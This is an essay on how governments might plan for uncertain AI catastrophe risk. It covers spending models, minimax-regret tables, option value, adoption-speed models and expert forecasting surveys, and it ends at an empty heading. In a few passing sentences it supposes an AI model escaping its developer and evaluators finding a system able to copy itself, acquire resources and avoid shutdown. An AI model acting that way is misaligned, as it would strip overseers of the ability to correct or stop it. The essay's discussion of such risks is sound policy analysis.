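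Being willing to pay that much to remove a risk doesn't mean that spending the money would remove it. Jones's model therefore divides output between consumption and mitigation, and makes the probability of catastrophe depend on how much society spends. If it spends a share *s* of output, the annual risk is

δ(*s*) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−α*s*)].

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the part of it that money could eventually remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Society should keep spending until the last dollar buys a reduction in risk worth one dollar.

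A simplified version, which treats each year separately and values every dollar of consumption equally, shows how sensitive the answer is. The table assumes that a life is worth $10 million, output is $86,000 per person, and spending can remove at most half of the risk.

| Effectiveness of spending | Best annual spending at a 0.1% yearly risk (about 1% over a decade) | Best annual spending at a 1% yearly risk (about 10% over a decade) |
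|---|---|---|
| Weak (α = 10): 1% of output removes about a tenth of the removable risk | Nothing | 17.6% of output |
| Strong (α = 50): 1% of output removes about two-fifths of it | 2.1% of output | 6.7% of output |

With weak tools and the lower risk, the first dollar buys only 58 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. If the risk is ten times higher, the best budget rises to more than a sixth of output, though this figure is too high because the simplification ignores that people would miss each further dollar more. Better tools make some spending worthwhile at the lower risk, but they reduce the best budget at the higher risk because less money is enough to remove most of the danger that can be removed.

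Jones's own calculations let all of these quantities vary. In most of the cases considered, spending at least 1 percent of output a year, or about $300 billion for the United States, is worthwhile even with no weight on future generations. This result does not depend on astronomical numbers of future lives or a willingness to bet on very small probabilities, so people who reject everything Wilkinson says about fanaticism could accept it.

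The value of life is a less reliable basis for setting a budget than it seems. Wage studies measure how much extra pay people want for accepting a risk of death of around 1 in 10,000. Applying the same rate to a 10 percent risk implies that each person would pay $1 million to avoid it, which most people could not afford. It is also unclear whether the death of everyone at once is only as bad as the same number of separate deaths. Many people think it is far worse, a view that would justify a larger budget.

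But the largest uncertainty is about α and φ. Economists have decades of wage data for estimating the value of life, but nobody has measured how much an extra billion dollars of safety research reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe. A government facing a 1 percent risk over the next decade should spend nothing on mitigation if the true α is in the weak row of the table, and about $600 billion a year if it is in the strong row.

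## Arguments for plans that do not need an agreed probability

In ordinary policy analysis, analysts settle their assumptions first and then calculate the best policy. Governments that can't agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is, or on how much safety a billion dollars buys, can't complete the first step. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), they may argue over assumptions and never act, or they may pick one forecast and adopt a plan that fails when events depart from it.

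Robust decision making starts from the plan rather than from an agreed probability. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), the method helps people identify strategies that might hold up, find where each is vulnerable and compare the trade-offs. RAND uses it in water planning, energy and coastal protection.

A water agency, for example, might list the things it can't predict, such as rainfall, population growth and the price of imported water. It would simulate each of its plans on a computer under thousands of combinations of these factors and look for those in which water runs short. Suppose its preferred plan fails whenever rainfall drops by a tenth and the population grows by a fifth. The agency might then buy land for a second reservoir without building it yet, and run the tests again.

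Nobody in this process has to say how likely a dry decade is. People who disagree about the climate can still agree on which conditions would defeat the plan, then argue about whether protection is worth its price. Robert Lempert, who helped develop the method, argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

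The water agency can use river models that hydrologists have tested, but Sarma and colleagues find that nobody has a validated model of how AI capabilities lead to effects on society. A robust plan for AI therefore relies more on judgement, though a small example worked by hand is enough to show the logic.

### Three plans and three futures

Suppose a government can do nothing, build capacity (hire experts, test advanced models and protect them from theft) or restrict development. AI progress might be slow, rapid and safe, or rapid and dangerous. The table gives an invented result, in trillions of dollars, for each plan in each future. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how far the result falls short of the best that any of the three plans achieves in that future.

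| Plan | Slow progress | Rapid and safe | Rapid and dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 (0) | 50 (0) | −100 (80) | 80 |
| Build capacity | 9 (1) | 47 (3) | −40 (20) | 20 |
| Restrict development | 7 (3) | 20 (30) | −20 (0) | 30 |

A planner who wants to minimise the largest regret builds capacity, even though that plan isn't the best in any of the three futures. Doing nothing is disastrous if AI is dangerous, and restriction gives up a great deal if AI is safe. A planner using maximin would choose restriction, because its worst result, −20, is better than the other plans' worst results of −40 and −100.

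The answer depends heavily on the loss that would remain in the dangerous future after building capacity. If that loss were 60, the regret from building capacity there would be 40, and restriction would be the better choice. The switch comes at a loss of 50. In this example, people who want to build capacity and people who want to restrict development disagree about how much testers and secure data centres would help once a dangerous system exists. They can investigate that without first agreeing on how likely such a system is.

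Strangely, the minimax regret rule can also switch from one plan to another because of a third plan that it rejects. Suppose someone proposes a worldwide ban, with results of 2, 0 and 0. The rule rejects the ban, which has a regret of 50 if AI is safe. But the ban raises the best available result in the dangerous future from −20 to 0, so the regret of building capacity in that future doubles to 40. The largest regret for restriction stays at 30, so the rule now favours restriction over building capacity.

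This matters less if planners use the table to find weaknesses and repair them. Building capacity does worst in the dangerous future, so the government might also commit to restricting development if its tests reveal a serious danger. Suppose the combined plan yields 9, 45 and −25. False alarms account for the loss of 2 in the safe future. Compared with the original three plans, its largest regret is only 5. But the −25 assumes that the warning comes in time, and if it doesn't, the result is −40 again.

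### What a delay is worth

The combined plan does well because it leaves a decision open until the government knows more, which economists call option value. Suppose an AI system could run a country's power grid, but couldn't be removed once installed. It would bring $100 billion in benefits if it is safe and $300 billion in losses if it isn't. If the chance of danger is 20 percent, installing it now has an expected value of $20 billion (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300), so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

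Now suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the system is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth. Waiting has an expected value of $72 billion, because the government gains $90 billion if the system is safe and loses nothing if it isn't. That is $52 billion more than the expected value of deploying immediately. Waiting is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 3 percent, so the exact probability matters less than one might expect.

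The case for waiting depends largely on installation being irreversible. If the government could remove the system after losing $10 billion, installing it at once would be worth $78 billion, which is better than waiting. Delay would also be worthless if nobody learned anything from the year of testing.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) builds a model of a whole economy around this idea. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, which would come at an unpredictable time and do damage in proportion to how capable it has become. Some of the sectors already using the technology would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming.

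A sector should switch when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being caught. In a slightly simplified form, the condition is

*N* − *O* > *p* × λ × η × [*O*/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − 1) × *N*/(ρ − *g*ₙ)].

*N* and *O* are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, which grow at rates *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ. *p* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. *D* is the damage as a multiple of *N*, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The part in square brackets is the permanent loss to a sector that can't switch back, which is the output it could have had from the old technology plus any damage beyond what the new technology still produces.

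In their main example, Acemoglu and Lensman start *p* at 20 percent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also count lesser misuses. They assume that a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, that half of the sectors using the technology get stuck with it, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, *p* falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent.

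A better technology should spread more slowly because the harm from a disaster grows along with the technology and continues forever in a trapped sector. With a discount rate of 4 percent, the permanent loss is about 71 times the first year's damage in the slower case and 500 times in the faster one. Delay also gives up relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In the faster case, the safest sectors switch after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones have to wait much longer.

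Acemoglu and Lensman advise readers to interpret these results cautiously. In the model, society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, so nothing is learned from early trials. They accept that experiments in a few sectors could be worthwhile if using the technology revealed dangers or safe methods. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption. The model also requires growth to stay below the 4 percent discount rate, so it doesn't apply to the 10 percent growth in Charles Jones's example. It also covers only adoption, and keeping AI out of hospitals for 20 years wouldn't protect anyone from an AI model that escapes from the company that built it.

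The model also depends on probabilities. If *p* starts at 2 percent instead of 20, the same equation gives full adoption after about 14 years in the slower case and 23 in the faster one. Two people whose estimates of the risk differ tenfold should therefore both want gradual adoption, but at very different speeds.

Private firms would move faster than either of them wants, because the firms bear only part of the damage. The ideal remedy in the model is a separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected harm that its firms ignore. Where such taxes are impractical, the government can keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

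### Preparations meant to suit many futures

Advocates of early preparation often appeal to what Sarma and colleagues call the asymmetry of costs. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and the government isn't ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, the government has only trained experts and built testing facilities earlier than it needed to, and it can still use them. Sarma and colleagues also list drawbacks of early action that are easier to overlook. Compliance rules can protect large companies from start-ups and hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued because of them.

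They respond by sorting policies according to how much each depends on when AGI arrives. Technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination are useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is coming soon, and a wait-and-see approach to AI's effect on jobs makes sense only if it isn't. Governments can still adopt such policies, but they should be open about the timeline they are assuming and revisit that assumption as evidence arrives.

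In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They assume that transformative AI might arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, that its military uses will make some government oversight necessary, and that building the capacity for oversight takes years. They recommend reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, government testing, better hiring and stronger security for model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Some of this would take little effort; they estimate that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

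The "radical" part is the budget, which they think should be almost unlimited. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of wasting its money, a 5 percent chance of some positive effect would justify the cost "a thousand times over". This expected value argument omits the size of the effect. For a $1 billion programme with a 5 percent chance of success to repay its cost a thousand times over on average, success would have to be worth $20 trillion, far more than "some" positive effect implies. In Jones's spending model, even the first dollar may not be worth spending if the tools are weak and the risk is low. The better argument for hiring evaluators is that they cost little and the government would have work for them in most futures.

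In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain why some preparations can't wait. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. To illustrate, they imagine the twentieth century sped up in the same way, with people still thinking, negotiating and sleeping at their usual pace. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

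MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot leave all such problems to an aligned superintelligence (one that does what they intend), as many hope to, because some problems will come before it does and some solutions will no longer be available afterwards. For example, rivals might agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but the winner would have little reason to agree later. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore propose spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, building AI tools that improve collective decisions, and starting work on laws for new subjects such as the rights of digital beings and property claims in space. Some of these proposals are more robust than others. Better decision-making tools would help even if progress were slow, while rules for claiming property in space might go unused for generations.

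### Getting through the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) gives the United States the narrower aim of avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the transition takes. The strategy isn't meant to win the race with China or slow it down. On a RAND podcast (2026), Frelinger and Mueller compare the transition to shooting unmapped rapids, where a crew can't choose the speed of the water and has to keep the boat upright.

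The word "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, the United States worried that a surprise attack could disarm it, which gave leaders a reason to act fast in a crisis. By the late 1960s, both superpowers had weapons that could survive a first strike, so their leaders could wait, and a misunderstanding was less likely to be fatal. Frelinger and Mueller want leaders to have similar time to wait in a crisis over AI. They would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against AI-enabled attacks, so that neither country feels it must strike because the other seems about to pull ahead. As they acknowledge, this plan is meant to prevent war between states. It helps less with loss of control, because an escaped AI system may not respond to deterrence as a government would.

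Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also want more resilience, but for a different reason. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They argue that it must also withstand attacks and failures, so that hospitals, for example, can still treat patients when their computers are down. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and have founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab to study it.

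They also want to reform institutions so that people get the benefits of AI sooner. For instance, they would look for quicker ways to test new drugs that AI helps to discover, instead of treating any delay from clinical trials as fixed. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise presents resilience as part of a competitive national strategy.

These proposals use similar terms but disagree about the future. Winter and Bullock emphasize preventing the theft of model weights, which helps most if the dangerous models are few and closely held. Kapoor and colleagues plan for a world where such models have already spread. A government that can't tell which situation it will face should want some measures from both proposals.

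### Triggers for changing course

A plan that leaves options open needs a way to decide when to use them. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers, observable events that planners choose in advance, with different triggers for different types of policy. Security measures should depend on what a model can do, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous before it goes on sale. Job losses and falling wages can trigger help for workers, although governments need years to create the retraining and insurance schemes they would then expand. Support for research should continue whether or not any trigger occurs.

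They give two examples of events that should make planners reconsider a long timeline: an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. It may be hard to tell when the second has happened. Winter and Bullock report that, according to engineers at some leading laboratories, AI already writes a significant majority of the code for new systems. Whether this amounts to automating half of the research depends on the definition, and the companies hold most of the data.

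Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think people can't specify the right thresholds far in advance, so they would use indicators to structure regular reviews. The drawback is that, without an automatic response, officials can explain the evidence away.

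Winter and Bullock suggest that the government adopt if-then rules now, to take effect only when a specified event occurs. These are harder to evade, but lawmakers may choose the wrong event. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its leading reasoning system. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions. Another compromise would be an automatic response that lapses unless officials renew it, such as a 60-day delay in releasing a model.

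### Whether such measures are "no regret"

RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* describes "no regret" investments as those that would benefit societies today whether or not a new risk materialises. Stronger cybersecurity probably qualifies, but most of the other measures don't, at least if regret has its technical meaning. In the table, building capacity has a regret of 1 even when progress is slow, so "low regret" would be a fairer name for it.

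Preparing for unlikely outcomes takes scarce expertise and ministers' limited time, as well as money. Governments have few people who understand advanced AI, and anyone testing models for bioweapons risks can't spend that time helping the health service use AI well. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), the announcement of Winter and Bullock's essay, accepts that some safety measures hold back innovation and recommends only those that wouldn't do so significantly. This makes its recommendations easier to defend but excludes some of the measures that might matter most.

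Rules can also outlast the reasons for them. Winter and Bullock stress how hard it is to change a regulatory system once it exists, and cite a 1992 American law on home audio taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Giving agencies more freedom to update the rules helps, but also gives them power they could abuse.

Because of this danger, the two leave broader emergency powers off their list. They cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for wartime emergencies and foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. But they admit that a government might want these powers in a real emergency, when it could need to force a company to change a model quickly. Their plan therefore gives up some protection from a dangerous AI to protect citizens from a bad government.

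The measures may also be too weak. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their preparations would not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines, so they conclude that governments should start immediately with whatever they can do quickly. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* describes a related weakness in responsible scaling policies, the rules AI companies write for handling increasingly dangerous models. Such a policy can stop one company from deploying a model, but it does little to help many organisations respond together after something goes wrong.

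People who favour a ban might therefore see these proposals as a distraction. Winter and Bullock, writing in April 2026, advise them to support optionality anyway, because a treaty prohibiting frontier AI had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. This is good advice if modest laws make stronger ones easier to pass later, but not if legislators pass the modest ones and then consider the matter closed.

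### How probabilities come back in

A planner who never writes down a probability still has to decide which futures to include, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. If the government in the table drops the rapid and dangerous future as too far-fetched, doing nothing has no regret and becomes the best plan. If it drops the rapid and safe future instead, the largest regret from restriction falls to 3, and restriction becomes the best plan.

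Adding futures causes the opposite problem. Winter and Bullock point out that advanced AI might prevent a pandemic. Suppose the government adds a future in which a terrible pandemic is coming and only AI developed at full speed can stop it, with results of 0 for doing nothing, −90 for building capacity and −200 for restriction. The largest regret from building capacity is now 90, against 80 for doing nothing, so under the minimax regret rule the government should do nothing. The rule ignores probability, so the government cannot give this future less weight even if it is much less likely than the others. Anyone who can invent a bad enough future can therefore control the government's choice of plan, much as the mugger controls Pascal's choice in Pascal's mugging.

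Running thousands of futures through a computer doesn't remove the difficulty, because the share of runs in which a plan fails depends on which futures the analyst chose to include. Readers may mistake failure in 5 percent of the runs for a 5 percent chance of failure.

A better approach is to ask at the end how high or low the probabilities would have to be to change the decision. In the original table, suppose that slow progress and rapid, safe progress are equally likely if the danger doesn't materialise. Building capacity then has the highest expected value as long as the chance of the dangerous future is between about 3 and 42 percent. An official who puts that chance at 5 percent and a colleague who puts it at 40 percent can both support building capacity.

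A third official, who puts the chance at 1 percent, should vote against the plan. At that risk it is worth only about $600 billion, but it costs an average of $2 trillion in the two harmless futures. The other two officials could try to change this official's mind about the risk, but it may be easier to find a cheaper plan.

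## What surveys and forecasting tournaments find

The three officials in that example put the chance of danger at 1, 5 and 40 percent, but real forecasters differ far more. In the largest forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, the highest superforecaster estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of zero. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record on questions that resolve within a year or two, mostly about world affairs. Most readers see only the medians, which don't show this spread and depend heavily on who answered and how the researchers asked the question.

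### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects. They estimated the chances of various disasters, wrote their reasons and argued with one another. The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

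The table gives the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
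| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and months of debate changed few minds, even among the most active participants. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that the answers partly reflect a general view of how fragile the world is.

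The 3 percent figure comes from only 29 AI experts, who were not a typical sample of their field. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and the effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading threat. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

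Some participants blame the set-up for the failure to agree. They debated in comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details by then. Another suspected that people had become loyal to their own camp.

### A longer argument between fewer people

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried a more intensive format in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants held video calls, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

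The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause extinction or a near-permanent collapse by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of the debate.

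The researchers also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether evaluators such as METR would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take such a demonstration seriously, while the worried group would find several years without one reassuring. But learning the answer would only narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Since the answer to one of the best available questions would have so little effect, most of the disagreement will probably continue past 2030.

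The two sides agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. Both put the chance that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at around 90 percent. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being. They disagreed mostly about speed. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics accepted that AI could be dangerous, but thought people would have centuries to deal with it.

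### From 5 percent to 1 in 15 million

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their estimates by filling in X in the phrase "1-in-X chance". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

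The estimated chance of extinction from all causes fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. With eight billion people alive, that is a drop from 400 million expected deaths to about 530. A government would reorganise its whole budget around the problem if it believed the higher estimate, but would have more urgent priorities if it believed the lower one.

The cause of the drop is unclear because the follow-up both asked for odds and showed people a list of rare events. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested testing the two changes separately by showing some people the same rare events as percentages and others ordinary events as odds, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6).

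Both versions probably distorted the answers. Few people write a number like 0.0001 percent, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may put down 1 or 5 percent. The list of examples probably lowered the answers instead. The median answer was 1 in 15 million, slightly below the probability of the rarest event that the graduates are known to have seen on the list, so many of them may have meant only that extinction is less likely than a given baby becoming president. Treating the lower number as the public's true belief would be a mistake.

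The organisers tested only the public in this way, so it is unknown whether experts are as easily swayed. One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. The superforecasters' answers give this some support. They put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001 percent, so the percentage format did not stop them from using tiny numbers. But even a much smaller effect could matter a great deal. If a new format lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of 1,000, their 3 percent would become 0.003 percent.

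The wording of a question affects the dates experts give. The largest survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues (2025), had 2,778 respondents. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that framing the question differently, with the same definition, can move such dates by 10 to 15 years, which is about as large as the change between the surveys.

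### What a larger panel expects

Since June 2025 the institute has run a monthly survey of a new group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The panel is a broader group than the tournament's experts, and repeating questions shows whether people change their minds.

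The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the panel's eighth survey, in which experts and superforecasters both expected AI to matter more by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. Experts now give it a 35 percent chance of being a "technology of the century" like electricity, a 24 percent chance of being a "technology of the millennium" like agriculture, and an 11 percent chance of changing the planet's fate as much as the rise of humans did. Superforecasters raised their estimates about twice as much as experts did, from a lower starting point, and the public's estimates hardly changed.

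The same survey asked about AGI, defined strictly as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every such occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If it does arrive, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and 20 percent by 2039. Those timelines are long by AI companies' standards, but a pension fund or a ministry planning a power station should not treat a 20 percent chance within 13 years as remote.

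The panel's ninth survey asked about catastrophe, defined as in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' median forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. If progress is slow, the median chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If it is rapid, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 percent. Even that 10 percent is slightly lower than the 12 percent the tournament's AI experts gave for 2100 without assuming rapid progress. This is more evidence that the choice of experts affects the result.

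Conditional forecasts are more useful to planners than a single number because planners can apply their own estimate of how likely the condition is. Someone who gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance, and treats every other case as slow, would put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at about 3 percent. If new evidence raised the chance of rapid progress to 50 percent, that estimate would double to 6 percent.

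Estimates also depend heavily on the threshold for a catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. They could count a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms as catastrophic, whereas a threshold of a tenth of humanity requires about 800 million deaths. The panel's experts give a 62 percent chance that, by 2050, AI will cause a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

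Even careful researchers can misreport what a forecast means. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but they had asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who was certain that 23 percent would choose "rapid" and about half would choose "moderate" would see no chance of "rapid" being the most common choice. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account after readers pointed out the mistake, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows.

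### What the public fears

The public expects less of AI than experts do and is also less optimistic about it. In the 2026 surveys, the public put the chance of that smaller kind of AI disaster by 2050 at 35 percent, while experts put it at 62 percent. Yet only 42 percent of the public expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters. Two-thirds of the public and two-thirds of experts think AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

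Poll results about extinction vary greatly with the wording of the question. In a 2023 YouGov poll that gave no time frame, 44 percent of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause the end of the human race. In a Rethink Priorities survey the same year, 66 percent said AI was "not at all likely" to cause extinction within 10 years, and only 4 percent named it as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42 percent for nuclear war. Selective use of these results could make voters seem either very worried about AI or barely concerned. Such polls are better evidence of whether people would support precautions than of how probable the danger is.

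### Whether the economists' forecasts fit together

Most planners will care about growth and jobs well before they care about extinction. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the questions.

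The researchers described three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by 2030, and the economists gave each a probability, averaged here. In the slow scenario (38.6 percent), AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario (47.4 percent), it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person up to five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario (14.0 percent), AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. The economists thus put 61.4 percent on moderate or rapid progress.

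Their economic forecasts look surprisingly modest by comparison. The table gives median forecasts of annual growth in US output for 2045–49. Growth averaged 2.4 percent in the five years to 2025.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | 80% range if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
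| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists' forecasts are roughly consistent with each other. They give the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance and forecast 3.5 percent growth in it, so growth in the other two scenarios needs to average about 2.3 percent for the overall figure to be 2.5 percent. (Medians don't combine exactly like this, but the approximation is good enough here.) The overall forecast stays near the trend because economists think rapid progress is unlikely and would add only one percentage point to growth even if it happened.

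Some individual economists fail a stricter test, which compares their uncertainty overall with their uncertainty about the rapid scenario. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance and thinks growth would then have a 50 percent chance of exceeding 5 percent. The overall chance of growth above 5 percent must then be at least 10 percent, so an overall forecast of 2 percent would be a contradiction. Karger and colleagues found contradictions of this kind in 11 to 21 percent of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question and date. These economists seem to have forgotten the rapid scenario when they made their overall forecast, a natural mistake but a serious one for anyone planning for unlikely outcomes.

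It is unclear whether 3.5 percent growth is a sensible forecast for a world with such powerful machines. The economists most often explained it by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also cited an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that some doubted whether any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so even in them, law or custom could keep much of it out of use.

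The labour forecasts are compatible with this. In the rapid scenario, economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, which lowers annual growth by roughly half a percentage point. They also expect output per worker to be growing by 4 percent a year by then, so overall growth would be about 3.5 percent a year.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little change by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect modest growth in the late 2040s, when machines that outdo people at most tasks would have existed for 15 years or more. Electricity was slow to raise productivity because people had to redesign their factories, and in the rapid scenario AI could do much of the redesigning. So 3.5 percent growth seems low, unless physical bottlenecks or regulation hold back most of what the machines could do. But the 30 percent growth that some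 theorists discuss is far above any group's median forecast, and Charles Jones's example of 10 percent growth is outside the economists' 80 percent range.

Karger and colleagues also found that economists disagree mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that they disagree mostly about how good AI will become. If Karger and colleagues are right, a more impressive model won't settle the argument, and economists who accept that it is impressive may still forecast growth near the trend.

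The median also leaves out some alarming possibilities. In the rapid scenario, the economists' combined forecasts give about a 14 percent chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults will be in the labour force by 2050. The scenario itself has a 14 percent chance, so the chance of both is roughly 2 percent. Tens of millions of people would have left work, so a finance ministry might reasonably prepare for this outcome even though it is unlikely.

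Retraining for displaced workers, the policy economists like best, may not suit the rapid scenario. About 72 percent support it, but several warned that machines might take over jobs faster than people could retrain. Only 14 percent support a guaranteed federal job for anyone who wants one, compared with 57 percent of the public. These preferences make sense if progress is slow or moderate, as most economists expect, but a government could also draft a larger programme now in case progress is rapid.

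### How the forecasts have turned out so far

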